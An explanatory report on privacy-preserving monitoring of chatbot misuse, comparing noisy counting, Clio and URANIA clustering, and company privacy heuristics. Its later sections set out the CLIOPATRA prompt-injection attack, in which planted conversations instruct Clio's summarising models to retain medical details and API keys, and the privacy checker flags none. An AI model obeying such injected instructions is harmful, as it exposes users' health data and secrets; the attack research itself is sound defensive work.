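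Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that with δ = 0, the expected worst error of any private method over n time steps must grow at least as fast as (log n)². The tree's error grows at this rate, so better designs can reduce it only by a constant factor. The limit applies even if the company has the whole year's data before it publishes anything.

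The tree protects one event, not everything a user does. Dwork and colleagues were considering a website where people check whether they have swine flu, and assumed that each person would use it once. They warned that this assumption is unreasonable for a search engine, and a chatbot is much more like a search engine than a flu website.

To protect a user's whole history, Dwork and colleagues suggest publishing a figure and repeating it until it is clearly out of date. The noise then depends mainly on how often the figure changes, rather than on how many days the company publishes it, so this works for figures that change rarely. Dwork and colleagues also proved that no method can protect a user's whole history and be accurate for a figure that repeatedly rises by a large amount.

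### Paying only for alarms

A company that only wants to know about surges doesn't need a number every day. The sparse vector technique reports only whether a noisy count has passed a noisy threshold. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, use a standard version, which works like this:

1. The company chooses a threshold, such as 1,700 flagged users. The program adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε to it and keeps the result secret.
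2. Each day, the program counts the flagged users and adds fresh Laplace noise with a scale of 4/ε.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, the program reports "no alarm" and continues with the same noisy threshold the next day.
4. If the noisy count is above the noisy threshold, the program reports an alarm and stops.

Quiet days add no privacy loss because they all share the noise in the threshold. Suppose the classifier flags Anna every day, which raises every count by 1. If the threshold had also happened to be 1 higher, every quiet day would have stayed quiet. With noise at a scale of 2/ε, the probabilities of those two thresholds differ by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), however many quiet days there were. The day of the alarm also needs an adjustment of at most 2 to that day's noise, which contributes another factor of at most e^(ε/2). Multiplying the two gives e^ε, so the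 whole year satisfies the guarantee at ε, even for someone the classifier flags every day.

For m checks and a failure probability of β, the standard bound on the error is

8 · ln(2m/β) / ε

With 365 checks, ε = 1 and β = 5%, this is about 77 users. If ordinary days stay more than 77 below the threshold, there is a 95% chance, over all the days together, that none of them sets off an alarm and that the first day more than 77 above the threshold does. By the same standard, the daily Laplace counts would have an error of about 3,250, not 1,100.

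The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks. Checking every minute would raise the error from 77 to 135. Checking 2,000 series every day, for example ten kinds of misuse in each of 200 countries, would raise it to 138, but the first alarm in any series would end monitoring of them all.

Some growth in error with the number of checks is unavoidable. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that must not raise an alarm while a running total is below half of some threshold, but must raise one by the time the total reaches the threshold. The paper proves that no private program can do this reliably if the threshold is below about half the logarithm of the number of checks. For daily checks over a year, that is only a handful of users, so the theorem does not rule out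 methods much better than the standard bound.

Privacy loss has to grow with the number of alarms. In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) examined versions of the technique that supposedly avoided this. They found an error in the proof and showed that an attacker could use these versions to recover exact counts, especially small ones.

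### Which surges would it catch?

The bound of 77 is conservative. If a company calculates directly from the two noise distributions, it can set the threshold 34 users above its highest ordinary count and still have at most a 5% chance that noise causes a false alarm during the year. A count 44 above the highest ordinary one then has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm the same day.

Ordinary counts also vary by chance. If the average is 1,500 a day, there is about a 95% chance that no day in the year will exceed 1,640. For an average of 12, the corresponding figure is 26. The smallest daily counts that would reliably set off an alarm at ε = 1 are therefore:

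| Average daily count | Without privacy noise | With noise, calculated directly | With noise, by the standard bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,641 (up 9%) | 1,684 (up 12%) | 1,794 (up 20%) |
| 12 | 27 (about double) | 70 (about six times) | 180 (15 times) |

The noise makes little difference for the large service, but a new fraud campaign with 20 accounts a day would go unnoticed in the small country.

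Counting over a longer period would catch that campaign later. Suppose the company checks how many different users the classifier has flagged in the past 30 days. One user can still change this count by at most 1. If the campaign used 20 new accounts every day, it would set off the alarm after about six days.

A fixed threshold also fails when the service is growing. The company can instead test how far today's count exceeds the previous week's average. One user can also change that difference by at most 1. Neither test would detect a single user who sends a thousand harmful requests a day, because that user counts once. A new version of the classifier that flags more harmless users could look like a surge in misuse.

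### Evidence from simulations and disease surveillance

Cummings and colleagues tested a private alarm on a simulated stream of yes-or-no data. The share of yeses jumped from 20% to 80% at the 5,000th observation, and the alarm checked the latest 700 observations at a time. They aimed for at most a 10% chance of a false alarm and at least a 90% chance of detecting the change within 350 observations. They found a threshold that met both targets at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. In another test, on data from a bell curve whose average shifted by one standard deviation, the private versions raised many false alarms.

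This test is easier than chatbot monitoring, where misuse might double from 0.15% to 0.3% of conversations. Cummings and colleagues left a jump from 20% to 40% out of the simulated stream because detecting it would have required more than 700 observations at a time.

The delay depends on how much each observation reveals after noise is added. *Differentially Private Online Community Detection for Censored Block Models* (2024) proves that, for changes in networks, the average delay is at most about ln γ / I, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and I measures how strongly one noisy observation separates the new situation from the old. The same ratio applies to simple counts. With one false alarm per billion conversations and a perfect classifier, detecting that doubling takes about 36,000 conversations without noise. If every phone randomises its own answer at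 ε = 1, detection takes about 17 million. A very large service might collect that many in a day, but a small one never would.

Repeated reports from the same phones add further noise. *Randomize the Future* (2021) presents a method for this local model whose error grows with the square root of how often each user's data change. The method therefore works better for traits that rarely change than for daily behaviour.

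Disease surveillance is the closest real-world counterpart to counting distressed users. *Adaptively Sharing Time-Series with Differential Privacy* (2012) tested FAST, which adds noise to each count and then smooths the series using earlier values. The paper defined an outbreak as a jump of more than 5% of the series' median between consecutive counts. FAST consistently detected these jumps better than Laplace noise alone.

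A later test applied FAST to simulated daily case counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with ε = 1. In a series averaging 90 cases a day, a standard outbreak detector caught 35.48% of outbreak days from the exact counts and 35.25% from the private ones. Privacy barely reduced detection, but the detector missed nearly two-thirds of outbreak days either way. The test did not measure how soon the detector caught each outbreak.

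The small loss in accuracy depends on assuming that nobody would appear in the flu counts more than twice in ten years. Survey data suggested that this was true of 99.9% of patients. Without this assumption, the noise would have been about 1,800 times larger. A chatbot company can't assume that a user in distress will show signs of it at most twice in ten years, so it would need either a strict cap on how often each user is counted or much more noise.

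Evidence from computer security is more limited. *Exploring the Integration of Differential Privacy in Cybersecurity Analytics* (Sedraoui, Benmachiche and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding noise to queries about security logs and choosing ε by experiment.

Hospitals can detect outbreaks together without pooling their counts. In *Federated epidemic surveillance* (Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder, 2025), each hospital tests its own data for a rise of more than 30% and shares only the p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be without such a rise. Combining these p-values often detected surges about as well as pooling the counts. AI companies could look for a shared rise in fraud the same way, but a p-value computed from exact data is not differentially private.

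### When the budget runs out

The sparse vector technique stops after its first alarm, even a false one. A fraudster could open a few hundred accounts in January to set off the alarm, then start the real campaign in March. The alarm also doesn't show how large the surge is, and publishing its size uses more of the privacy budget.

Allowing several alarms makes each less accurate. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) gives an error bound of 8c · ln(2mc/β) / ε for c alarms. The bound rises from 77 for one alarm to about 450 for five alarms a year. Adding Gaussian noise to every daily count would then be slightly more accurate, with an error of about 400 across the whole year, and would also show the size of each surge.

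The company could instead renew the budget every month. A new alarm system at ε = 1 each month would have an error bound of 57. If a year's twelve systems had to share a total ε of 1, the bound for each would be about 680. Renewal is tempting because monitoring has no set end date. Cohen and colleagues note that most industrial uses of differential privacy collect and analyse users' data repeatedly, for example every day.

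Privacy losses continue to add up even when the privacy budget is renewed, because January's results are still available in February. Someone who appears in the data every month could have a total ε of 12 by the end of the year, enough to raise a suspicion about them from 1% to 99.9%. With daily renewal, the total could reach 365, which is too high to provide meaningful protection.

Renewing the privacy budget is easier to defend for people who appear only once, since their total ε stays at 1. People the classifier flags month after month, such as someone who has had suicidal thoughts all year, lose the most protection. A company that advertises ε = 1 should therefore also state the period that figure covers.

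Bairaktari and colleagues point to research on privacy expiration, in which the guarantee for each event gradually weakens as the event ages. This at least makes the loss of privacy explicit. Expiration seems reasonable for a question about last year's tax return, but a conversation about a suicide attempt can remain sensitive for decades.

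## Can it discover kinds of misuse that nobody was looking for?

A differentially private system can discover a new kind of misuse once it appears in hundreds or thousands of conversations. But existing systems miss many smaller topics, and new misuse usually appears in few conversations at first.

The counts and alarms described so far depend on a classifier, and someone has to decide what it looks for. A fraud scheme that nobody has thought of isn't counted. To find one, a company can have software group conversations by content, then check whether any group looks suspicious. Anthropic's Clio, which the company had renamed Anthropic Insights by August 2026, works this way. It is a usage-insight system, in which analysts see descriptions of groups of conversations instead of transcripts. Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee. Google's URANIA does much the same job with differential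 privacy, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by adding the guarantee.

### How Clio groups conversations

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. Clio then groups the answers with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a set number of centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and short description. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad category, such as writing assistance, to a narrow one, such as help with a dark comedy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost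 about $49.

Four measures keep personal details away from the analyst. The model that reads the conversations leaves private information out of its answers. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that describes the clusters is also instructed to omit private details, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains them.

These protections are heuristic, so no theorem limits how much one conversation can change a description. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to such rich text. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz later got around the protections by planting conversations (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026).

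To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial transcripts in several languages from a known set of topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. The 5% figure implies about 20 topics, with an average of nearly 1,000 transcripts each. The test is good evidence that Clio can recover common topics, but not that it can find one with only a few dozen conversations.

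### Clio in safety investigations

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. This version keeps clusters of any size and skips the automated privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Employees who use Clio for research see only broad patterns and have no access to raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

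The safety version uncovered a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam. Many accounts had asked Claude for keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so running a classifier on them one at a time would have given no reason to flag them. Clio grouped the conversations into one large cluster, staff investigated the accounts, and Anthropic removed them for coordinated abuse.

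Clio also grouped sexually explicit role-play conversations from many accounts that used the same complex prompt, and helped expose several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some abusers had varied their text enough to evade simple matching, but Clio groups conversations by meaning.

User-level differential privacy would barely affect detection of a spam cluster of 500 accounts, but it would hide the resellers no matter how much traffic they sent, because they had only a few accounts.

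Staff also used Clio when they expected trouble but didn't know what form it would take. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, they clustered a large sample of conversations in which it used one. Before the US elections that year, they had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then clustered those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

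Clusters can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged job applications, programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, the classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations. This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the ratings.

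The research version can reveal misuse too. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. None of the groups set out to study misuse, but some clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules. The company shares such aggregated findings with its safety team.

Analysts can't assume these descriptions are accurate. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Clio's prompts favour clear descriptions of harm, so the software flags some harmless conversations as concerning. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is.

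Even without differential privacy, small groups are hard to find. The research version of Clio drops or merges clusters below its minimum size, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after an outside audit. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### How URANIA adds noise

URANIA follows the same plan as Clio but limits the effect of each conversation on what analysts see. It has five steps:

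1. A language model summarises each conversation in one sentence of up to 20 words, and another program turns the sentence into an embedding. Analysts see neither, so this step needs no noise.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps the assignments secret.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
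4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts these votes, adds noise to the counts and keeps the top keywords.
5. A language model writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

The total ε is the sum of the budgets for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword votes, however many clusters there are. If the company builds the keyword list from its users' conversations instead of public data, that adds a fourth budget.

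Liu and colleagues tested four privacy settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They named the settings after the budgets for clustering and keyword votes, and spent another 1 on the cluster sizes and 1 on the keyword list in each:

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword votes | ε for sizes and list | Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 72.3% |
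| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7.8% |

The "high privacy" setting therefore has a total ε of 5, which could raise a 1% suspicion about someone to 60%. At ε = 17, the odds can change by a factor of 24 million, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Each budget also covers only one conversation, not everything from one user.

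Liu and colleagues also tried an attack on URANIA at ε = 21. They ran the system 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations, and included one sensitive conversation about health in half of the runs. The attacker guessed whether the sensitive conversation was included from how closely any of the summaries resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against an imitation of Clio. With 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance, although Knop and Liu (2025) call these results clear in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. The attack was also weak, since it did little better than guessing even against the imitation of Clio, which has no privacy guarantee.

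### Fewer topics, but summaries that judges prefer

Topic coverage is the share of topics in the Clio imitation's summaries that also appear in URANIA's. It fell from 72.3% at the loosest privacy setting to 7.8% at the strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. With no privacy noise, coverage was 90.7%, so the system's design accounts for only a small part of the loss.

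Yet when Liu and colleagues gave a language model a conversation and each system's summary of it, the model picked URANIA's as the better one 62% to 70% of the time, and 64% of the time even at the strictest setting.

The two results are compatible because they give rare topics different weights. Suppose ten common topics account for 90% of conversations, and 90 rare topics share the rest. A system that finds only the common topics has 10% coverage, but it has a suitable summary for nine out of ten conversations drawn at random. The judge sees mostly common topics, so missing the rare ones barely affects its judgments, even though they matter most to someone looking for new misuse.

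The judge may also have favored vague summaries. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the Clio imitation filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges might be better at noticing this loss of detail.

A summary can also be preferred over another without being good. When a language model scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, with URANIA's summaries scoring slightly higher.

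### How many people have to share a topic?

A topic's name can expose someone even if the count beside it is noisy. If only one user has asked about an obscure poison, a list of topics that includes the poison reveals that somebody asked. Partition selection prevents this by adding noise to the number of users in each category and releasing the category's name only if the noisy count passes a threshold. URANIA uses this method to build keyword lists from private conversations.

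The threshold has to be high enough that a category with only one user passes with a probability of at most δ. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the noisy count must exceed

τ = ⌈(1/ε) · ln((e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / ((e^ε + 1) · δ))⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, τ is 11, so a category needs a noisy count of at least 12. One with 14 users passes 96% of the time. If each user can contribute to five categories, the formula uses ε/5 and δ/5 instead, which raises the bar considerably:

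| ε | Smallest noisy count that passes, one category per user | Smallest noisy count that passes, five categories per user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87 | 427 |
| 1 | 12 | 56 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 |

At ε = 1, the thresholds of 12 and 56 are both below the minimum of 100 users that OpenAI applies to groups in its research on ChatGPT use. A company that already accepts that minimum would lose nothing more from either threshold.

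The threshold therefore isn't the main reason that URANIA loses topics. Liu and colleagues used the same privacy budget for cluster sizes and the keyword list at every setting, so noise in those steps can't explain why coverage fell. They attribute the drop mostly to the private clustering, which produced fewer usable centres as its budget shrank. The budget for keyword votes shrank too, but noisier votes worsen cluster descriptions without removing clusters.

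Private clustering works poorly on small groups because a centre has to stay almost the same when one conversation is removed. One simple method adds up the embeddings in a cluster, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of conversations. URANIA's embedding model represents each conversation as a point with 768 coordinates, at distance 1 from the origin. At ε = 2 and a δ of one in a million, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Across all 768 coordinates, the noise moves the sum a distance of about 62.

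In a cluster of 15,000 conversations, the centre moves by 0.004. With 150 conversations it moves by 0.4, which may be enough to put it in a neighbouring topic. With 15 it moves by about 4. No two conversations can be more than 2 apart, so the centre would end up far from every conversation, including those in its own cluster.

URANIA's clustering algorithm is more sophisticated, but Liu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure. Many cluster centres were badly placed, and some had no conversations assigned to them. Even the first reduction in total ε, from 17 to 14, cut the number of clusters by 11% and coverage by 36%. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't identify which ones from their tests.

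A small cluster that is kept may still get a useless description. Because each conversation can contribute five keywords, the noise in each keyword's count at ε = 1 has a scale of 5. Across 200 counts, the largest noise value is typically about 25. If 15 conversations all contribute the keyword "phishing", a random word will probably still outrank it.

### A scheme without a keyword

The keyword list may also lack the right word for a new kind of misuse. Suppose several thousand people use a chatbot to write messages for a new kind of investment fraud, which they call by a slang name. The private clustering may group all their conversations together because they have similar meanings. But if the list has no word for the scheme, or even for fraud, the description might mention only finance, messaging and customer service, which would give an analyst no reason to investigate.

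Liu and colleagues tried several ways of making the keyword list. One used only an older public collection of chatbot conversations, which can't contain the slang of a scheme that started later. Another had a language model suggest keywords for each private conversation, then applied partition selection, which yielded several thousand keywords. The model cut these to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative words if there were too many. A slang name could therefore pass the privacy threshold and still be cut in favour of words like "Python" or "homework".

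A hybrid list started from the public keywords and added new ones from private conversations where necessary. At the "low privacy" setting, it covered 44.6% of topics, compared with 51.4% for the public list alone and 58.9% for the list based on private conversations. None of these figures measures how well a list covers new topics, because the test didn't distinguish new topics from old ones.

Liu and colleagues, and Knop and Liu, all suggest that such a system could help companies enforce their safety policies, but the tests of URANIA didn't measure whether it could find misuse. One of the broad categories it produced was "AI Ethics, Harmful Content, and Societal Impact". An analyst would presumably learn nothing new from that label, since it shows only that harmful content exists.

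A company could improve its chances by filtering conversations first, as Anthropic did before the elections. For example, it could run URANIA only on conversations that a classifier rates as somewhat suspicious. The filter processes each conversation separately and releases nothing, so it doesn't add to ε. With fewer recipes and homework questions taking up cluster centres, more of the clusters would describe possible misuse.

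But the amount of noise would stay the same, so it would still hide a scheme with 15 conversations. The filter could also exclude the most novel cases. It would probably have excluded the search-engine spam that Clio found, since each conversation looked harmless on its own.

### Newer systems

Google has since used URANIA on its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people asked the Gemini chatbot to make or edit images. The study produced roughly 800 clusters, such as business card designs and floor plans, with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, less than a hundredth of the ε in Liu and colleagues' strictest test.

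Random sampling helps to explain how such a small ε is possible. If each conversation enters the sample with probability q, an analysis of the sample at ε₀ gives everyone in the full population a guarantee of

ε = ln(1 + q · (e^ε₀ − 1))

For instance, an analysis at ε₀ = 5 would satisfy ε = 0.04 if it sampled about one conversation in 3,600. This works well for common uses of a very large service, but a scheme with 10,000 conversations would have only about three in the sample, too few for any version of URANIA to detect.

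The study was also designed to describe ordinary use. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that fitted none of their five categories, though a new kind of misuse might have been among them. They dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and within recreational use they kept only clusters that matched social media trends they already knew about. These were sensible choices for a study of how people make images, but they would defeat a search for new kinds of misuse.

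*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the private clustering. A language model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each document, without choosing the keywords from a fixed list. Partition selection releases the common keywords with noisy counts. A language model proposes topics based on these keywords, then sorts each document into one topic. The system repeats the process within each topic to find subtopics. Each level of the hierarchy adds to the total ε, however many topics it contains.

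They compared CALLIOPE with URANIA on six public text collections, including banking queries, film reviews and financial news. In one test, a language model was given five documents from one cluster and had to pick the matching description. It did much better with CALLIOPE's descriptions than with URANIA's. The two systems performed about equally well when the task was to spot a document that didn't belong with the others. CALLIOPE used half as much total privacy budget as URANIA, but running it on the largest collection cost about $175, compared with $40 for URANIA.

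The main improvement for discovering misuse is that a new slang name can become a keyword if enough people share it. Suppose CALLIOPE has a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, builds two levels of topics and allows five keywords per document. It uses half of each level's ε for keywords, so the threshold formula above gives a minimum of about 250 documents. If users or the language model describe the same scheme in several different ways, each name has to reach that minimum separately.

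CALLIOPE also works better than URANIA under a tight privacy budget. URANIA's clusters become almost random, while CALLIOPE releases fewer keywords and produces broader topics. If no keyword passes the threshold, the language model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics may describe most conversations reasonably well, but they are unlikely to include a kind of misuse that nobody has seen before.

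Other researchers rely more on categories chosen in advance. *SHIP* (2026) combines a predefined taxonomy with a step for open discovery. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) has no discovery step and measures a fixed list of concepts, such as incorrect information on credit reports. The fixed list makes it easier to protect all of a user's data, because the system can cap that user's total contribution across the concepts.

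Razeghi tested this system by planting artificial records about one concept that was already on the list. The concept rarely appeared in the results with few planted records, and appeared more often as their number grew. In the main tests, the system reported only the ten largest of up to 200 concepts, so even a known type of misuse would have been left out unless it was among the most common subjects.

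One advantage of a fixed list is that analysts can compare one month with the next. URANIA learns new clusters from each set of conversations, so a cluster in March may have no exact counterpart in April. Anthropic warns that even Clio, which adds no privacy noise, produces different clusters when it runs twice on the same data. Cohen and colleagues say that telling noise from real new trends as conversations arrive remains an open problem. An analyst comparing two monthly lists of clusters could find apparently new topics even if users had done the same things in both months.

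## How private are usage reports that lack a formal guarantee?

Most of the big AI companies use heuristics instead of differential privacy to protect users' privacy when they study conversations. These protections seem to work against people who only read the published reports, but they are weaker against someone who can add conversations to the data. Researchers who added conversations to a copy of Clio extracted the diseases mentioned in some test chats, and could tell which of the extracted answers were reliable.

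That weakness is the main reason to accept less accurate reports in exchange for a formal guarantee. At its strictest setting, URANIA covered only 7.8% of the topics that an imitation of Clio found, which is a lot to give up if redaction and minimum group sizes protect people just as well.

### What companies use instead of noise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all first remove personal details, then report on groups. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) describe Google's method in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. They used it on 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. *CLIOPATRA*, the study that attacked Clio, outlines OpenAI's and Microsoft's systems.

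| Company | How it removes personal details | What it reports | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Clio) | A language model leaves them out when it summarises each chat | Written descriptions of clusters | Minimum numbers of chats and accounts, and an automated privacy check |
| OpenAI | A tool called Privacy Filter deletes them | Totals for fixed labels, up to 333 per classifier | At least 100 users per result |
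| Microsoft (health chats with Copilot) | Software scrubs the transcripts | Named clusters of summaries | Summaries should not repeat the user's words |
| Google (ATLAS) | Filters delete contact, financial and health details, and random codes replace user IDs | Clusters matched to official lists of jobs and activities | At least 10 users per cluster, and only a small team has access |

Google uses both approaches. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used URANIA for their image study, with a total ε of at most 0.04, but ATLAS has no comparable figure.

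An attacker with fake accounts can get around a fixed minimum group size. Suppose a company publishes every category with at least 10 users, and an attacker opens nine accounts that all ask about the same rare disease. If the category appears in the report, somebody else asked about it. An attacker who has reason to think that only Anna could be the tenth user can infer that she asked about the disease, and perhaps that she has it.

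With the noisy threshold described earlier, at ε = 1, Anna's presence can multiply the chance that a category is published by at most about 2.7, apart from δ, however many fake accounts the attacker opens. But the threshold protects only the list of categories, and a description that a language model writes from users' conversations can reveal much more.

### Planting conversations in a copy of Clio

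In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a version of Clio that they ran themselves, and reported the weakness to Anthropic. Their attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and tries to find out what disease the person has.

The attacker plants conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster as the target's. The planted conversations also contain instructions telling Clio's own language models to keep medical details in the summary, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker then searches the published summaries for one that matches the target. A minimum cluster size doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's own conversations are enough to meet it.

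The researchers repeated the attack for 100 artificial medical chats, hiding each one among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Each chat mentioned one of 47 diseases. For comparison, a language model given the age, sex and symptom but not Clio's output guessed the right disease 22% of the time.

They tested Clio with four families of language models. In the basic attack, the attacker runs a simple text search for the disease in the summaries and makes an informed guess if the search finds nothing. A stronger version uses a language model to read the summaries. In a cautious version, the attacker uses the text search but answers only if it finds a match.

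| Models running Clio | Right answers, text search | Right answers, language model | Chats the cautious version answered | Cautious answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack can extract the medical history from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. The abstract doesn't explain the figure, but it matches the cautious attack on Qwen, which gave 65 answers and got 64 right. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, for which the equivalent figure is 17%.

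Even the 34% for Claude overstates how much the summaries revealed. Of the 34 right answers in 100 chats, 17 came from the summaries and 17 were lucky guesses about the other 83 chats. Guessing would also have got about four of the first 17 right, so the attack exposed roughly 13 people in 100 whose disease a well-informed guesser would have missed.

The cautious attack is still the more worrying one, because an attacker who knows which answers are right can act on them, while one who is right 34% of the time can't do much with any single answer. The cautious attack got all 17 of its answers right. That is a small sample, consistent with a true precision as low as about 80%, though even 80% would be enough for a blackmailer.

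Clio's first safeguard let much of this information through. The small Claude model that summarises each chat has instructions to leave out personally identifying information, but its summaries still mentioned the disease in 49% of the test chats and the person's sex in 53%. The researchers used Claude Haiku 3, an old model that Anthropic also used in the original Clio. A newer model might be better at following the privacy instructions, or at following the attacker's.

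The attack also works on other kinds of secret. In another test, users asked for help building an app and included an API key, a password that lets one program use another. The attacker recovered the exact key from 56 of 100 chats, whereas guessing would almost never have worked. However, the users had also asked the chatbot to keep the key unchanged, which probably made the leak more likely.

### How the attack fares in larger datasets

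A test with 1,000 chats is much easier for the attacker than a real study. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so Clio sorted 1,000 chats into only about 20 clusters, and the planted chats had a good chance of landing in the target's cluster. With 100,000 chats, there were about 2,000 clusters.

In tests on larger datasets, the attacker knew five symptoms. With Claude models, the cautious attack gave an answer for 26% of the targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, and it was never wrong. The 2% figure is two people out of 100, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic's recent studies with outside researchers each used about 250,000 conversations, so the attack would presumably succeed less often on them.

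An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size can plant extra conversations to make it more likely that the cluster is large enough, but Clio writes each description from a sample of the cluster, and the target's chat may not be in that sample. With 1,000 planted conversations among 100,000 real ones, 9% of targets landed in the right cluster. If Clio sampled 50 chats from each cluster, it would pick the target's about 5% of the time, so the attack could expose at most about one target in 200.

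Random sampling of the whole service is a bigger obstacle. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the study, and Anna's chat would have a 0.1% chance of being included. Combined with the 2% success rate, this means the attacker would have about a one in 50,000 chance of learning her disease from that chat. The chance would be higher if she had discussed her illness in many conversations.

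These odds are reassuring for most people, but they depend on the sampling rate, the number of clusters and the attacker's skill. The company controls only some of these.

### The privacy check that flagged nothing

Clio's last automated defence is a language model that rates each cluster description from 1 to 5 for privacy and removes those rated 1 or 2. Across the four families of models, the researchers gave it 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none and gave 57.7% the best rating. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference.

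The reasons given for the checker's ratings were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that ages and symptoms are common. Those reasons are true, but a checker that reads only the description can't account for what readers already know. A description of an 18-year-old man with a fever, a stiff neck and a history of meningitis fits many people, but it identifies one of them to a reader who already knows that he was ill that week.

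Human reviewers might notice a cluster that consists of one patient's medical history, so the researchers designed a version of the attack that disguises the leaked disease as part of an ordinary request. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version produced an answer for 25% of the targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised one, and its answers were still always correct. Only about 15% of the disguised descriptions contained an age, sex or symptom. The researchers didn't show the descriptions to human reviewers, so it isn't known how many would get past Anthropic's staff.

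### The same attack on URANIA

The researchers also attacked a simplified version of URANIA that they had set up to be as vulnerable as possible. Its keyword list included every disease, and it published clusters of any size. These are the shares of the cautious attack's answers that were right:

| Models | Clio | URANIA, ε = 50 | URANIA, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
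| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The noise works by sometimes making a disease that nobody in the cluster mentioned appear among the top keywords, so the attacker can no longer trust the description. Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also helped build URANIA, but the team did not adapt the attack to it. The attack still worked perfectly against the Qwen version at ε = 50.

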